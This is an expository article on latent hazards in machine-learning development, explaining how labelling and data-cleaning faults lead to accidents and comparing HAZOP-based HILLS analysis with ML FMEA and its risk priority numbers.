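# Latent hazards in machine-learning development

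## What a latent hazard is

A latent hazard is a fault in how people built a machine-learning component that cannot hurt anyone by itself but can lead to an accident once the component controls or advises something in the world. Machine learning means producing software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing out its rules, so the faults include wrong labels on the examples, missing kinds of example, and unsuitable settings for the fitting. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) gave the term this meaning in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, which analyses an underwater robot that has to find its own dock. The idea is older and comes from the study of ferry sinkings, reactor accidents and other disasters whose causes had been in place long beforehand.

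### From a label to a collision

Suppose a company is building a car that brakes for pedestrians. It hires people to draw boxes around the pedestrians in a large set of street images. Its written instructions describe people walking, standing and running but leave out people in wheelchairs, so the labellers don't draw boxes around them. Training adjusts the model wherever its output disagrees with the boxes, so marking a wheelchair user counts as an error, and the model learns not to do it. The finished detector misses most people in wheelchairs. Some months after the car goes on sale, a woman in a wheelchair crosses in front of one of the cars. The detector misses her, and the car hits her without braking.

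Most of the vocabulary for this chain comes from the US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. A mishap is an event, or series of events, that unintentionally kills or injures someone, causes occupational illness, or damages equipment, property or the environment. The mishap here is the collision. A hazard is "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" of that sort. The hazard here is that a car unable to detect wheelchair users drives on streets where people use wheelchairs. A causal factor is a mechanism that triggers the hazard, such as the labelling instruction.

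The word "deviation" comes from safety reviews of chemical plants, where it means a departure from what the designers intended. The labellers in this story made no mistake. The deviation was in the instruction they followed, because the company wanted a car that brakes for anybody in the road and the instruction departed from that. An analyst who took the instruction as the statement of intent would find nothing wrong.

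The wording of MIL-STD-882E does not settle which links in a causal chain count as hazards. The Department of Defense includes data in its definition of a system, along with hardware, software and personnel, so one could call a defective set of labels a hazard. In *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a talk to defence engineers, Green (2023) instead lists mislabelled data, missing scenarios and poor validation methods among the causal factors. This reserves "hazard" for the state that puts people in danger, but it is an interpretation, because the standard had no guidance on machine learning at the time, as Green noted.

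Other definitions place the hazard at a different point in the chain of events. ISO 26262, a road-vehicle standard, ties a hazard to "malfunctioning behaviour of the item" (quoted in Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*). It is debatable whether the detector malfunctions, since training makes a model, in the paper's phrase, "correct by construction" with respect to its training set. System-theoretic process analysis, a method that treats safety as a control problem, has a narrower definition.

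The car is invented, but a public research dataset has a similar gap. *nuScenes* (2020), a collection of recordings from test vehicles, labels 23 classes of object. Its detection challenge merges similar classes and removes those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which leaves ten. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all become "pedestrian", while wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices become "void". Rarity alone cannot explain the difference, since the *data card nuScenes* lists only 727 annotations of police officers and 503 of wheelchairs, against 208,240 of adults. It also files wheelchairs under a pedestrian heading. Somebody judged police officers, but not wheelchairs, similar enough to other pedestrians to merge. A detector trained only on the challenge classes gets no example of a wheelchair labelled "pedestrian". nuScenes is a benchmark for comparing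 research methods, so the mapping is not evidence about any car on sale.

Many driving datasets do not distinguish wheelchair users from other pedestrians. *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a dataset of people with mobility aids, finds that widely used datasets mainly label general categories such as pedestrians, cars and cyclists. A developer who relies on these labels cannot count the wheelchair users in the data or measure how well a detector finds them.

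### The development pipeline

Engineers use the word "pipeline" for the steps that produce a learned component: requesting, collecting, labelling and cleaning data, then training, testing, deploying and retraining the model. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) groups these steps into four stages (data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment) and draws them as a spiral, because data gathered while one model is deployed can be used to train the next.

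Development of a machine-learning model starts with a statement of what the model has to do and what data that will take. For much ordinary software, a statement of the task can be complete. Salay and colleagues explain that this is harder for a task like recognising pedestrians, because people understand such categories partly through examples. An engineer can write partial rules, for instance that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, but has to leave the rest to the data. The examples then serve as much of the specification, and if the data request omits a kind of person, later reviewers have little else to check the data against.

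The data a team collects is a sample of what the system will meet, and the cases that matter most for safety are often rare. The cause of a weak result can also be hard to identify. For example, three detectors that the *nuScenes* team tested scored between 36% and 58% lower on night scenes than on the validation data as a whole. Poor light may be the reason, but the night scenes also contained very few objects, and labellers found poorly visible objects harder to mark.

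If labellers omit something that is there or mark it as irrelevant, the model never learns the association, according to *The Gold in Bias* (2026). Labellers may also assign it to the wrong class, either at random or in a pattern. Sources of such errors include ambiguous class definitions and a lack of expertise in the subject. The wheelchair instruction produces a systematic label error, one that recurs for the same kind of case, and labelling more data under the same instruction adds more of these errors.

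Engineers then clean the data by discarding corrupt records, bringing values into range and reconciling classes from different sources. Incomplete cleaning can leave values outside the range the model should receive, and even thorough cleaning can do damage if it follows a rule that is wrong for the purpose. In nuScenes, for example, the labellers marked the wheelchairs, but a rule about class size later removed them, so an audit of the labelling would not have found the problem.

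In training, engineers choose the model's structure and its hyperparameters, the settings that govern the fitting. The faults that Qi and colleagues listed in 2022 include a learning rate so large that parts of the network stop responding, and badly chosen settings that make an image-condensing layer lose information. Some models learn by trial and error from a reward score instead of from labels. For these, Qi and colleagues gave the example in 2023 of an automatic emergency brake whose developer leaves a secondary goal out of the reward.

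Testing can miss all this because it compares the model's output with the ground truth, the labels that the testers treat as correct. If the company labelled its test images under the same instruction as its training images, the ground truth also lacks wheelchair users, and a detector that ignores them gets a perfect score on those images. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) uses the term "data cascades" for the general pattern, in which early annotation errors carry through development and produce systems that pass validation but fail in deployment.

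After deployment, the component faces situations more complicated than those in the data, operator errors, and sometimes attacks. A deliberate deviation, such as poisoned training data, counts as a threat. Retraining can repair old faults or entrench them. For example, if engineers select new images in which the current detector marked a pedestrian, the people it misses will be left out of the next training set too. Salay and colleagues warn that retraining even on unchanged data may produce a different model, which makes it hard to reuse the old model's safety assessment.

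### The 2022 definition

The method that Qi and colleagues published in 2022 applies to learning-enabled systems, which are physical systems with at least one learned component. It divides such a system into three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component, and the inside of the model. Analysts look for deviations at each level. A deviation in the whole system can produce a hazard directly, as when an underwater robot gets no data from its camera and drifts on an erratic path. The method classes deviations at the two lower levels as latent hazards because they "pose indirect hazards from latent levels with no hardware components being interacted", and so cannot lead directly to a mishap. One such latent hazard is inaccurate labelling that lowers the accuracy of the robot's object detector.

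The paper applies its definition loosely. The text treats the latent hazard as the deviation, whereas the tables list "wrong label" as a deviation and its effect, "low prediction accuracy", as a latent hazard. Either reading is workable, and the term can reasonably cover both the deviation and its immediate effect on the model. The entry for localisation, the step in which the robot works out where it is, is a harder case. The paper places it at the development level and lists "lose estimation of position" as a latent hazard, with a broken sensor as one cause. But a sensor is hardware, and the failure happens in the water while the robot is working, so by the paper's own criterion the entry belongs with the whole system.

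A latent hazard has no direct physical pathway to harm, so whether it causes harm depends on other factors, any of which may prevent it. Missing labels do not guarantee a blind spot in the trained model, since a wheelchair user may look enough like other pedestrians for the detector to mark the person anyway. If the detector does miss someone, the car may carry a radar that registers any solid object, or a second detector trained on different data, which Salay and colleagues recommend as a way to expose recognition failures. A driver may also be watching. Where a model only advises, as in medical diagnosis, a doctor decides whether to act on its output. The car can also only hit a person the detector misses if that person is in its way.

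*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based aircraft landing, describes how a model may correctly handle inputs that could in principle trigger a fault introduced during development. Inputs that do trigger the fault are hard to find, especially when they look like ordinary data from the conditions the designers planned for.

A latent hazard can still be likely to cause harm, and the harm can be serious. If the car has no radar and the driver has learned to trust it, the only thing still needed for an accident is a wheelchair user at a crossing, even if nobody makes another mistake.

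The missing pathway also limits what investigators can learn from the accident. They can establish that the detector gave no output, but the cause may lie in the data, the structure of the model or the training. Qi and colleagues argue in a 2023 study that observing failures in operation is not enough to find the cause.

### Latent conditions before machine learning

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the applied psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures from latent failures. Active failures are errors by pilots, operators and crews that have an immediate effect. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger and breach the system's defences. They come mostly from people far from the scene, such as designers, managers and regulators.

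The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crew had failed to shut them, but they were also overworked and short-staffed, and managers were pressing them to keep a tight schedule. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock had left the ship with its bow low in the water that day. Reason also cited an analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. People were responsible for at least 92% of the 387 root causes, but only about 8% of the total originated with the operators. The US Department of Defense has since adopted the idea in its *DoD HFACS 8.0 Guide* (2023), a manual for accident investigators, which describes latent failures as lying dormant for "days, weeks, months or years" before a mishap.

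The wheelchair case has the same delay, dormancy and local trigger. Someone wrote the labelling instruction at a desk, perhaps years before the collision, and it did no damage until somebody crossed the road. Reason allowed for triggering states that are atypical without being abnormal, and the detector can fail in entirely ordinary conditions.

The comparison is imperfect because a crew's weakness changes from day to day more than a trained model's does. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location", with an accident possible when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. A crew that is dangerously tired tonight may be fine next week, but a trained model that nobody updates has the same hole every day. It repeats its fault on every input that matches in the features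 it responds to, which may not be the features a person would choose. For example, the detector could miss one wheelchair user in shade and mark another in sunlight. All hundred thousand cars in the fleet also run copies of the same detector and so share its fault, whereas some of the crews on a hundred thousand ferries would be rested.

That sameness helps engineers. Once somebody has found an input that exposes the fault, a tester can reproduce it at will, and one corrected model can replace every copy. The range of possible failures is also smaller. Reason thought that a condition such as time pressure could provoke an almost unlimited variety of unsafe acts, most of them unforeseeable. Salay and colleagues hold that a fault in a learned component, whatever its origin, can appear only as an incorrect output for some input.

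Reason's idea is also wider than the 2022 definition in one respect. By 2000 he was writing about latent conditions, and he said that the decisions behind them "may be mistaken, but they need not be". Dropping rare classes from a research benchmark is a sensible decision of that kind, and it becomes dangerous only if someone builds a car that relies on the result. A method that looks for departures from intent can miss such a decision because everyone intended it.

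Reason called latent failures "resident pathogens", comparing them to dormant germs in a body. He acknowledged that the metaphor's terms were still too vague, and that it would be worth little if people could identify latent failures only in retrospect, from the circumstances of a particular accident. He believed people could find them beforehand, because an analyst with access to a system can examine its latent failures even when nobody can foresee everything that might trigger an accident.

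### Four approaches and what divides them

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, 2025) finds that practitioners working on learned components seldom try to anticipate hazards before they occur. A team that wants to do so has four approaches available. It can go through the pipeline with guide words, such as "no", "less" or "wrong", and imagine a deviation at each step. It can list the ways each step may fail and score them. It can analyse development as a control structure, in which developers issue commands and receive feedback. Or it can test the finished model without examining how it was developed. The value of each approach depends on whether errors in development change a model's behaviour enough to matter, whether they have contributed to real accidents, whether analysts find them in advance, and whether anyone can estimate the probability that one will end in a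 mishap. Likelihood scores mean little without some estimate of that probability. A team that doubts whether analysts find faults in advance has good reason to favour testing, provided that its test data does not share the faults of its training data.

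## Finding deviations with guide words

The steps people take to produce a learned component are far fewer than the scenes it will encounter after deployment, which nobody can list in full. People request data, label it, clean it, choose settings and train the model, and a team can ask how each step might depart from the plan. This is the main argument for looking for latent hazards in advance, and it is strongest where testing fails. The detector that misses wheelchair users can get a perfect score on test images that share its faulty labels, but a reviewer who asks which pedestrians the labelling instruction leaves out could find the gap before anyone has trained a model.

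The technique for asking such questions comes from the chemical industry. In the early 1960s, three people at Imperial Chemical Industries, then a large British manufacturer, spent three days a week for four months going through the design of a new phenol plant. They first asked what alternatives there were to each feature of the design, and later asked how each feature might deviate from the design. The procedure became known as HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study. In 2022, Qi and colleagues adapted it to systems with learned components in HILLS, the method in which they named latent hazards. They started from HAZOP partly because it is easier to carry out and explain than system-theoretic process analysis.

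### How an ordinary HAZOP works

HAZOP assumes that a problem can arise only when something departs from the design intent, the behaviour the designer wants from each part of the system. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British edition of the international standard, divides a study into four steps: definition, preparation, examination, and documentation with follow-up.

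In the definition step, the people in charge set the scope and aims and pick a team. The team needs specialists from several disciplines and a trained leader. It then prepares by collecting drawings or other descriptions of the design, agreeing on how to keep records, and choosing its guide words. The seven basic words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Four more ("early", "late", "before" and "after") deal with time and order.

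During the examination, the team splits the system into parts, states the design intent of each part, and combines every relevant guide word with every element of that intent. For a pipe that should carry cooling water to a reactor, "no" and "flow" combine to give "no flow". The team works backwards to possible causes, such as a stopped pump or a closed valve, and forwards to the consequence, an overheating reactor. It checks for existing protection, such as a temperature alarm, and agrees on any action. Then it moves on to "less flow", "reverse flow" and the other combinations, skipping any that make no sense. In the last step, the team writes up the study, someone checks that the agreed actions happen, and the team re-examines any part that has changed.

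Although HAZOP began with fluids in pipes, the standard suits development work well. BSI describes the technique as particularly useful for flows of materials, people or data and for activities in a planned sequence, and a development pipeline has both a flow of data and a planned sequence. A team may also add its own guide words if it fixes them before the examination starts. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), which replaced the 2001 edition, also allows a part to be a step in a sequence of operations.

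However, a HAZOP examines only what appears in the description of the design, so it misses activities that are not in the diagram. It also takes the design intent as its baseline and does not verify it, although BSI wants the leader to make sure that the intent is correct and complete enough to proceed. For the wheelchair detector, the guide words can expose the faulty labelling instruction only if the team states the intent of the labelling step independently of that instruction. If the team writes "labellers mark everyone the car must brake for", the guide word "part of" directs them to the people the instruction leaves out.

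### Why HILLS has three levels

In Qi and colleagues' example, the underwater robot starts on a user's command and receives images from its camera. Software prepares the images and passes them to YOLO, a widely used type of object-detection model, which detects and locates objects in them. A path planner then uses the result to steer the robot.

Nobody labels data while the robot is operating, so labelling does not appear in the workflow diagram and an ordinary HAZOP of that diagram would miss it. This is the best reason for giving development its own level, but it rests only on the structure of the method, because Qi and colleagues did not have another team carry out an ordinary HAZOP on the same robot for comparison.

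HILLS therefore applies HAZOP separately to the system, the development lifecycle and the inside of the model. Analysts call the parts under study "nodes". In the docking example, the system nodes are the user, the hardware and data transmission. The lifecycle nodes are data collection, labelling, preprocessing, hyperparameter setting, deployment and localisation. The nodes inside the model are feature extraction and object detection. In a simple model of up to five layers, each layer is a node. In larger models such as YOLO, analysts group layers into blocks by function.

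The split also keeps each analysis manageable, since HAZOP has worked best on relatively simple systems. A system-level analysis can identify misclassification as a cause of a crash, but it has no node for examining why the model misclassified. The lifecycle level adds those nodes and covers mistakes by labellers and engineers, as well as attacks on the data. The inner level is included because a model could still perform badly after a thorough analysis of its development, for instance if the layers that should pick out visual features do so inaccurately.

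Analysts work downwards from the system level and can stop once they have found and mitigated all the hazards at the levels they have covered. Qi and colleagues assume that fixes at higher levels are easier. Stopping early saves effort, but a team that does so never looks for latent hazards. For example, if the team decides that acoustic guidance is enough to keep the robot on course whenever the camera or the detector fails, it has no reason to examine the labels. Any fault in them then goes unnoticed until the acoustic system breaks down or someone reuses the detector in a vehicle without one.

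A HAZOP is also hard to time. BSI recommends holding it just before the design is final, when there is enough detail to answer the questions and still time to change things, but a model that engineers keep retraining never has a final design. Both editions of the standard call for periodic reviews, and for a learned component it would be sensible to hold one whenever the data request, the labelling instruction or the training settings change.

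### Guide words for data and models

The old guide words need somewhat different definitions for machine learning. In a chemical plant, "less" might mean that an operator has added too little of an ingredient, whereas in HILLS it refers to the amount of data. Qi and colleagues redefine three existing words and add five.

| Guide word | Origin | Meaning in HILLS |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Redefined | A definition or setting is incomplete |
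| Less | Redefined | There is a smaller amount of data |
| More | Redefined | There is a large amount of data |
| Wrong | New | A setting or data value is wrong |
| Invalid | New | A data value or flow is invalid, and may conflict with other components |
| Incomplete | New | A data value is incomplete |
| Perturbed | New | An outside attacker has altered the data |
| Incapable | New | Nobody can label part of the data |

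"Incapable" is the least obvious of the guide words and perhaps the most useful. A labeller may face an image in which murky water hides most of the dock, or an object that fits none of the permitted classes. Any label is then a guess, and more careful labelling will not help. "Perturbed" extends the search beyond accidents to threats.

Some of the guide words overlap. "Part of" and "incomplete" differ mainly in whether the gap is in a definition or in a data value, and almost any fault is "wrong" in some way. The overlap does little harm when the aim is to prompt ideas, because finding the same fault twice adds only a few minutes of discussion. It causes more trouble when analysts use the words to link one level to another.

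The published tables, a selection from a fuller analysis, also use two words that are not among the eight guide words. They list attacks under "attacked" instead of "perturbed", and they include an "imprecise" extraction of features. No published row uses "less" or "more" as its guide word.

HILLS gives no special meaning to the guide words for order, but a team could still apply "before" and "after" to many steps in a pipeline. For example, an engineer might make slightly altered copies of the images, as is commonly done to enlarge a dataset, before setting some images aside for testing. Near-duplicates then end up in both the training and the test set, and the test result overstates the model's performance. A team that asks only about wrong or incomplete data could easily miss this, because every image and label may be correct.

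### From a labelling mistake to an erratic trajectory

The labelling row shows how an analysis proceeds. The node is labelling, and the activity is a person marking images by hand. Applying the guide word "wrong" to this activity gives the deviation "wrong label". The team then records "low prediction accuracy" as the consequence, a mistake by the labeller as a cause, and a sanity check of the ground truth as a mitigation.

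Qi and colleagues do not say what the check involves. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated version of the robot from the same project, whose detector has to recognise six objects, including the docking cage, an oil barrel and a gas tank. A simple program could confirm that every label names one of these six objects and that every box lies inside its image. That would catch a typing error but not an oil barrel labelled "gas tank". To catch that, a second person would have to relabel a sample or, in a simulator, a program could compare the labels with the object positions that the software already holds. A second labeller who follows the same faulty instruction will repeat its error, so a check for systematic label errors has to include the instruction.

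The table sets this row beside four others from the HILLS analysis.

| Node | Deviation | Latent hazard or threat | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | Labeller's mistake | Sanity check of ground truth |
| Data cleaning | Part of data cleaning | Incorrect data ranges | Incomplete cleaning | Consistency check, such as a check of value ranges |
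| Hyperparameter setting | Wrong setting | Inappropriate hyperparameter | Engineer's mistake | Sanity check of the hyperparameter |
| Data collection | Attacked | Data poisoning | Contaminated input data | Detection from records of where the data came from |
| Feature extraction, inside the network | Wrong extraction | "Dying ReLU" | Learning rate too large | Suitable learning rate |

In the cleaning row, the guide word "part of" helps an analyst find cleaning that somebody left unfinished. It would not help them find the rule that removed wheelchairs from the nuScenes detection classes, because the organisers applied that rule in full. The guide word "wrong" might help, if the team asked whether the rule suited the purpose.

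The last row involves ReLUs, units in a neural network that pass on positive values and output zero for negative ones. The learning rate controls how much each training correction changes the network's internal numbers. If the rate is too large, one correction can push a unit so far that it outputs zero for every input. Training then has no effect on it, because a unit stuck at zero provides no signal about which way to adjust it. If many units get stuck this way, the network extracts features badly.

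None of these faults acts directly on the thrusters, so the analyst has to trace a wrong label's effects to the system level to see how it could send the robot off course. One of the system-level hazards is "erratic trajectory", meaning that the robot moves into an unsafe area. In the published HILLS rows, this hazard results from missing or corrupted sensor data. Dong and colleagues supply a row that connects it to the detector. The node is the flow of data from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning, the deviation is "wrong value", and the cause is misclassification. The consequences include erratic navigation, an unsafe distance from the equipment that the robot inspects, and collision.

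A labeller might mark many images of the docking cage as "gas tank". The detector could learn this mistake and later report a gas tank when the cage is in front of the camera. The path planner would then treat the cage as an obstacle and send the robot around it, close to other equipment, which the robot could hit.

Two of the mitigations Dong and colleagues list could break this chain. Acoustic guidance can direct the robot to the dock without the camera. The robot can also keep a safe distance whenever it is uncertain, but this may not help against a label error, because a model trained on many consistently mislabelled examples can predict the wrong label with high confidence.

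### Linking the levels

The analyst who traced that chain used ordinary engineering knowledge. HILLS is meant to make finding such links more systematic by using the guide words. According to Qi and colleagues, deviations at the same level that share a guide word are strongly associated. When a guide word appears at two levels, the deviation at the higher level may be the main reason for the latent hazard at the lower one. For example, "no action" at the system level shares a word with "no localisation" at the lifecycle level, so the analyst should consider whether the two are causally connected.

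Related guide words can also suggest links between deviations. "No" includes "part of", so "no action" might be linked to "part of definition", as when some images have no defined label. "Invalid" and "incompatible" are close enough in meaning to suggest another link.

Qi and colleagues admit that the choice of guide words is subjective and that experts may use different words for the same cause. They say their procedure handles only the ideal case, in which experts use identical words, and leave other cases to future work. They also sketch a Bayesian network that would assign probabilities to the links.

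Judging by the published rows, identical guide words are not enough to establish a link either. The matching rule links "wrong label" to "wrong value" at the system level because they share a guide word, but the hazard in the published "wrong value" rows is loss of communication. That hazard results from broken hardware or from conflicting or delayed information, so a mislabelled image cannot cause it. A wrong label can cause "erratic trajectory", but the rule misses this link because that hazard appears only under "no action" and "part of action".

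Analysts who follow the rule will also look for the causes of most latent hazards in the wrong place. They will treat the higher level as the likely source of problems at the lower one, but the reason to analyse development is that its faults can cause hazards in the whole system. A fault at either level can cause problems at the other. For example, a broken sensor can stop localisation, and a bad label can disrupt navigation.

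One defence of the rule is that a shared word may be useful as a prompt, just as a guide word is useful even when many of its combinations lead nowhere. Qi and colleagues word their example cautiously, as something to consider. If a shared word is only a prompt, a false link leads to a short discussion, while missing a real link is worse because nothing in the procedure will bring it up again.

Matching causes with consequences works better on these tables. The cause in the "dying ReLU" row is a learning rate that is too large, an instance of the "wrong setting" in the hyperparameter row. Low prediction accuracy, the consequence in the labelling row, means more misclassification, which is the cause in the navigation row. Dong and colleagues do this when they turn HAZOP results into chains of events from initial causes to final consequences. BSI observes that teams can deal with linked systems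 by carrying the implications of a deviation from one part to the next, but that they often fail to do so in practice.

### Inconsistencies in the tables

HILLS also has weaknesses unrelated to how analysts link the levels. For one, its text and tables are inconsistent about whether a latent hazard is the deviation or its consequence. The tables' usage is easier to defend because it is the same at every level. At the system level, "no action" is the deviation and the resulting erratic trajectory is the hazard, so low prediction accuracy reasonably belongs in the corresponding column for development. Both the bad label and the inaccurate model fit IEC's definition of a hazard as a source of potential harm, and readers lose no information if they have both columns.

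The ambiguity matters more when someone counts the hazards. "Wrong label" and "incapable label" both lead to low prediction accuracy, so a team could count them as one latent hazard or two. Qi and colleagues suggest that a hazard found at several nodes may occur more often and so deserve higher priority. But the number of entries depends partly on how the analysts divided the system and laid out the table. Erratic trajectory appears in four of the seven published system-level rows, and three of those four list the same deviation and cause with different mitigations.

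The hyperparameter row lists "wrong setting" as the deviation and "inappropriate hyperparameter" as the latent hazard. These describe the same fault, and the row omits how the setting would affect the model. The loose definition makes this omission easy to miss.

The localisation rows are harder to defend. They list a broken sensor as a cause, although latent hazards are supposed to involve no hardware. One could reply that the definition applies to the deviation, not its cause. BSI points out that deviations in linked systems often have causes elsewhere, and a software step can fail because a sensor has broken. This reply accounts for the sensor, but not for the fact that a robot that has lost its position can still hit something directly.

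The deployment rows have a similar problem because they include attacks that add a calculated disturbance to the model's input. The model's sensitivity to such disturbances is latent, but the attack happens during operation. Analysts could record the sensitivity as a latent hazard and move the attack, along with the loss of position, to the system level without changing the rest of HILLS.

Another complaint is that some of the mitigations in the labelling rows in effect say only that the model should not have the problem. The latent hazard is low accuracy, and besides the sanity check, these rows recommend keeping the classifier's accuracy or reliability for critical objects above some value X. Both editions of the standard treat solutions as secondary, so a HAZOP does not have to solve the problems it finds. But IEC defines a control as a measure that modifies risk, and a target does not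 modify risk until somebody acts on it.

Dong and colleagues show how to derive the target from a safety requirement. They begin with what the mission requires, such as keeping a safe distance from underwater equipment, and use HAZOP to find what could violate the requirement. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. Once somebody has set a tolerable probability for the system failure, analysts can work down the tree to find a misclassification rate that keeps the risk within that limit, and use this rate as X. If the model falls short, engineers retrain it and measure again. The target is restricted to critical objects because some misclassifications do not affect safety.

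The value of X still depends on how much risk people will accept. Dong and colleagues suggest using the average performance of human divers and remote operators as the standard, but warn that there may be too little data on it. The measurement also relies on the test labels. If labellers called the docking cage a gas tank in both the training and test images, a detector that repeats their mistake can pass any accuracy threshold, so the sanity check of the ground truth has to come first.

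## Scoring failures at each step of development

A guide-word study produces a long list of deviations but does not rank them by priority. An engineer can check a learning rate in an afternoon, whereas relabelling a large dataset may take months, so the team has to decide which faults deserve the effort. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) adds scores to help with this decision. The team tabulates how each part or step can fail, with the causes, effects and existing controls, and rates each failure.

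Factories use a version called process FMEA, which examines the steps of production instead of the product. Inspecting finished brakes catches some bad ones, but controlling the machine that tightens the bolts can prevent more of them. In *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues applied this approach to machine learning. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. Schmitt said in a webinar that year (Torc Robotics, *ML FMEA Transcript*, 2025) that most safety analysis of software depends on the software being highly deterministic, while learned models are black boxes. Engineers cannot read a trained network line by line like ordinary code, but they can read the data requests and cleaning scripts used to produce it.

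### The risk priority number

In a process FMEA, engineers and others involved in the process go through it step by step and brainstorm the ways each step could fail. They rate each failure on three scales, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence is how often the failure is likely to arise. Detection is how likely the existing checks are to miss it, so a 10 means that they almost certainly would. The risk priority number is the product of the three:

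risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The score runs from 1 to 1,000. For failures with high scores, the team redesigns the step, adds a control or improves the checks. Schmitt and colleagues add that a safety engineer should plan for the system to either stop safely or keep working safely if the failure happens anyway.

### Eleven steps and their failures

The ML FMEA of 2025 divides development into eleven steps: collecting data requests, collecting data, ingesting the data (bringing it into storage), validating it, preprocessing it, training the model, tuning it, analysing it, deploying it, validating it, and analysing feedback from use. For each step, Schmitt and colleagues list several potential failures, each with a control. Four of these failures are below.

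| Step | Failure | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | The request is incomplete | The training set is incomplete | Define the problem clearly and match the request to the goal |
| Collect data | Collection is late or slow | The model learns from outdated conditions, such as the wrong season | Set limits on the place, season, time of day or weather of collection |
| Preprocess data | Engineers handle missing values badly | The data becomes biased | Follow standard cleaning procedures |
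| Validate model | The test set depends on or derives from other data | The model seems more reliable than it is | Collect and curate an independent dataset |

The last row covers near-duplicate images that can end up in both the training and the test set. A similar row for deployment covers models that keep learning in use. Such a model can learn something wrong that no test has covered. The control is to switch this learning off, though this requires more rounds of testing and release.

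Schmitt and colleagues also provide a worksheet with the steps, failure modes, causes and controls already filled in. For preprocessing, the guide word "missing" leads to the failure mode "insufficient data processing", caused by poor handling of missing values. "Incorrect" leads to much the same failure mode, caused by wrong scaling of the data. "Too little" leads to it as well, caused by inadequate feature engineering (deriving useful inputs from the raw data). The problems that the paper's text treats as failures are therefore causes in the worksheet. Qi and colleagues were similarly imprecise about whether a latent hazard is a deviation or its effect. In the worksheet, this affects scoring, because a team that rates the failure mode as a whole gives one number to three separate problems.

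Some of the controls do not fit their failures well. The control for inadequate feature engineering is to document all transformations, which helps an engineer trace a bad transformation but does not supply a missing one. The control for a badly chosen algorithm is to optimise the hyperparameters, but this normally finds the best settings for the algorithm already chosen. Schmitt and colleagues suggest using the worksheet as a checklist, so a team could tick off a control that has no effect on the fault beside it, although they expect teams to tailor the controls to their own model.

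Machine-learning engineers already know most of these controls, as Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge, but tend to apply them when a model performs poorly, without a safety analysis of the whole process. The worksheet links each control to a step and names an owner for any further action. It also gives safety assessors a format they know from other industries. After a failure on the road, engineers can search the rows for a step they did not control well enough.

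### The missing labelling step

Labelling is not one of the eleven steps. Schmitt and colleagues mention it only under preprocessing, where they give "active label cleaning", a way of correcting noisy labels, as an example from healthcare. A team that follows the list could therefore spend days on the pipeline without reading the labelling instruction. Someone might raise it while discussing the data request, but even if the team rightly requests street images with plenty of wheelchair users, the labellers may have no instruction to mark those users.

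*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds a step to the method for constructing ground truth or reward signals. The reward part would cover the case of the emergency brake whose developer left out a secondary goal. The paper also adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. It illustrates both additions with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot.

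Step Zero makes the severity rating meaningful. Missing wheelchair labels are dangerous in a detector that controls a car's brakes, but in a model that counts passers-by for a shop, the same omission would only make the count slightly wrong. A team that skips Step Zero and begins with the data request has no sound basis for rating the severity 9 rather than 2.

The 2025 paper left demonstrating the method's benefits on a real example to future work. By 2026 Schmitt and colleagues were describing it as a proven methodology, with perspectives from the automotive, aerospace, robotics and defence industries. Use in several industries is good evidence that teams find a method practical, but only a comparison could show whether those teams would have missed the same faults without it.

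### Why a fatal fault can rank below a nuisance

Suppose the company that builds the pedestrian detector scores two faults. One is the instruction that leaves out wheelchair users. It can kill someone, so the team rates its severity 9. The team thinks such omissions are fairly uncommon (4) and that its checks would probably miss one (7). The other is a scaling error in preprocessing that makes the car slow down for shadows. This is only a nuisance (5), but it is common (8) and as hard to detect (7).

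| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic label error | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
| Slowing for shadows | 5 | 8 | 7 | 280 |

If the team works down from the highest number, it will fix the shadows first.

The ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet multiplying the ratings treats it as if it were. If the team squared its severity ratings, the levels would stay in the same order and carry the same information. But the label error would then score 81 × 4 × 7 = 2,268 and the shadow error 25 × 8 × 7 = 1,400, reversing their priorities.

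Using real quantities instead of ratings would avoid the problem. If a collision did 1,000 times as much harm as a needless slowdown, and the shadow error caused 50 times as many incidents, the label error would do 20 times as much harm overall. The ratings shrink the first ratio from 1,000 to 1.8 and the second from 50 to 2. They also produce odd ties. An even milder fault, with severity 4 and occurrence 9, would score 4 × 9 × 7 = 252, the same as the label error.

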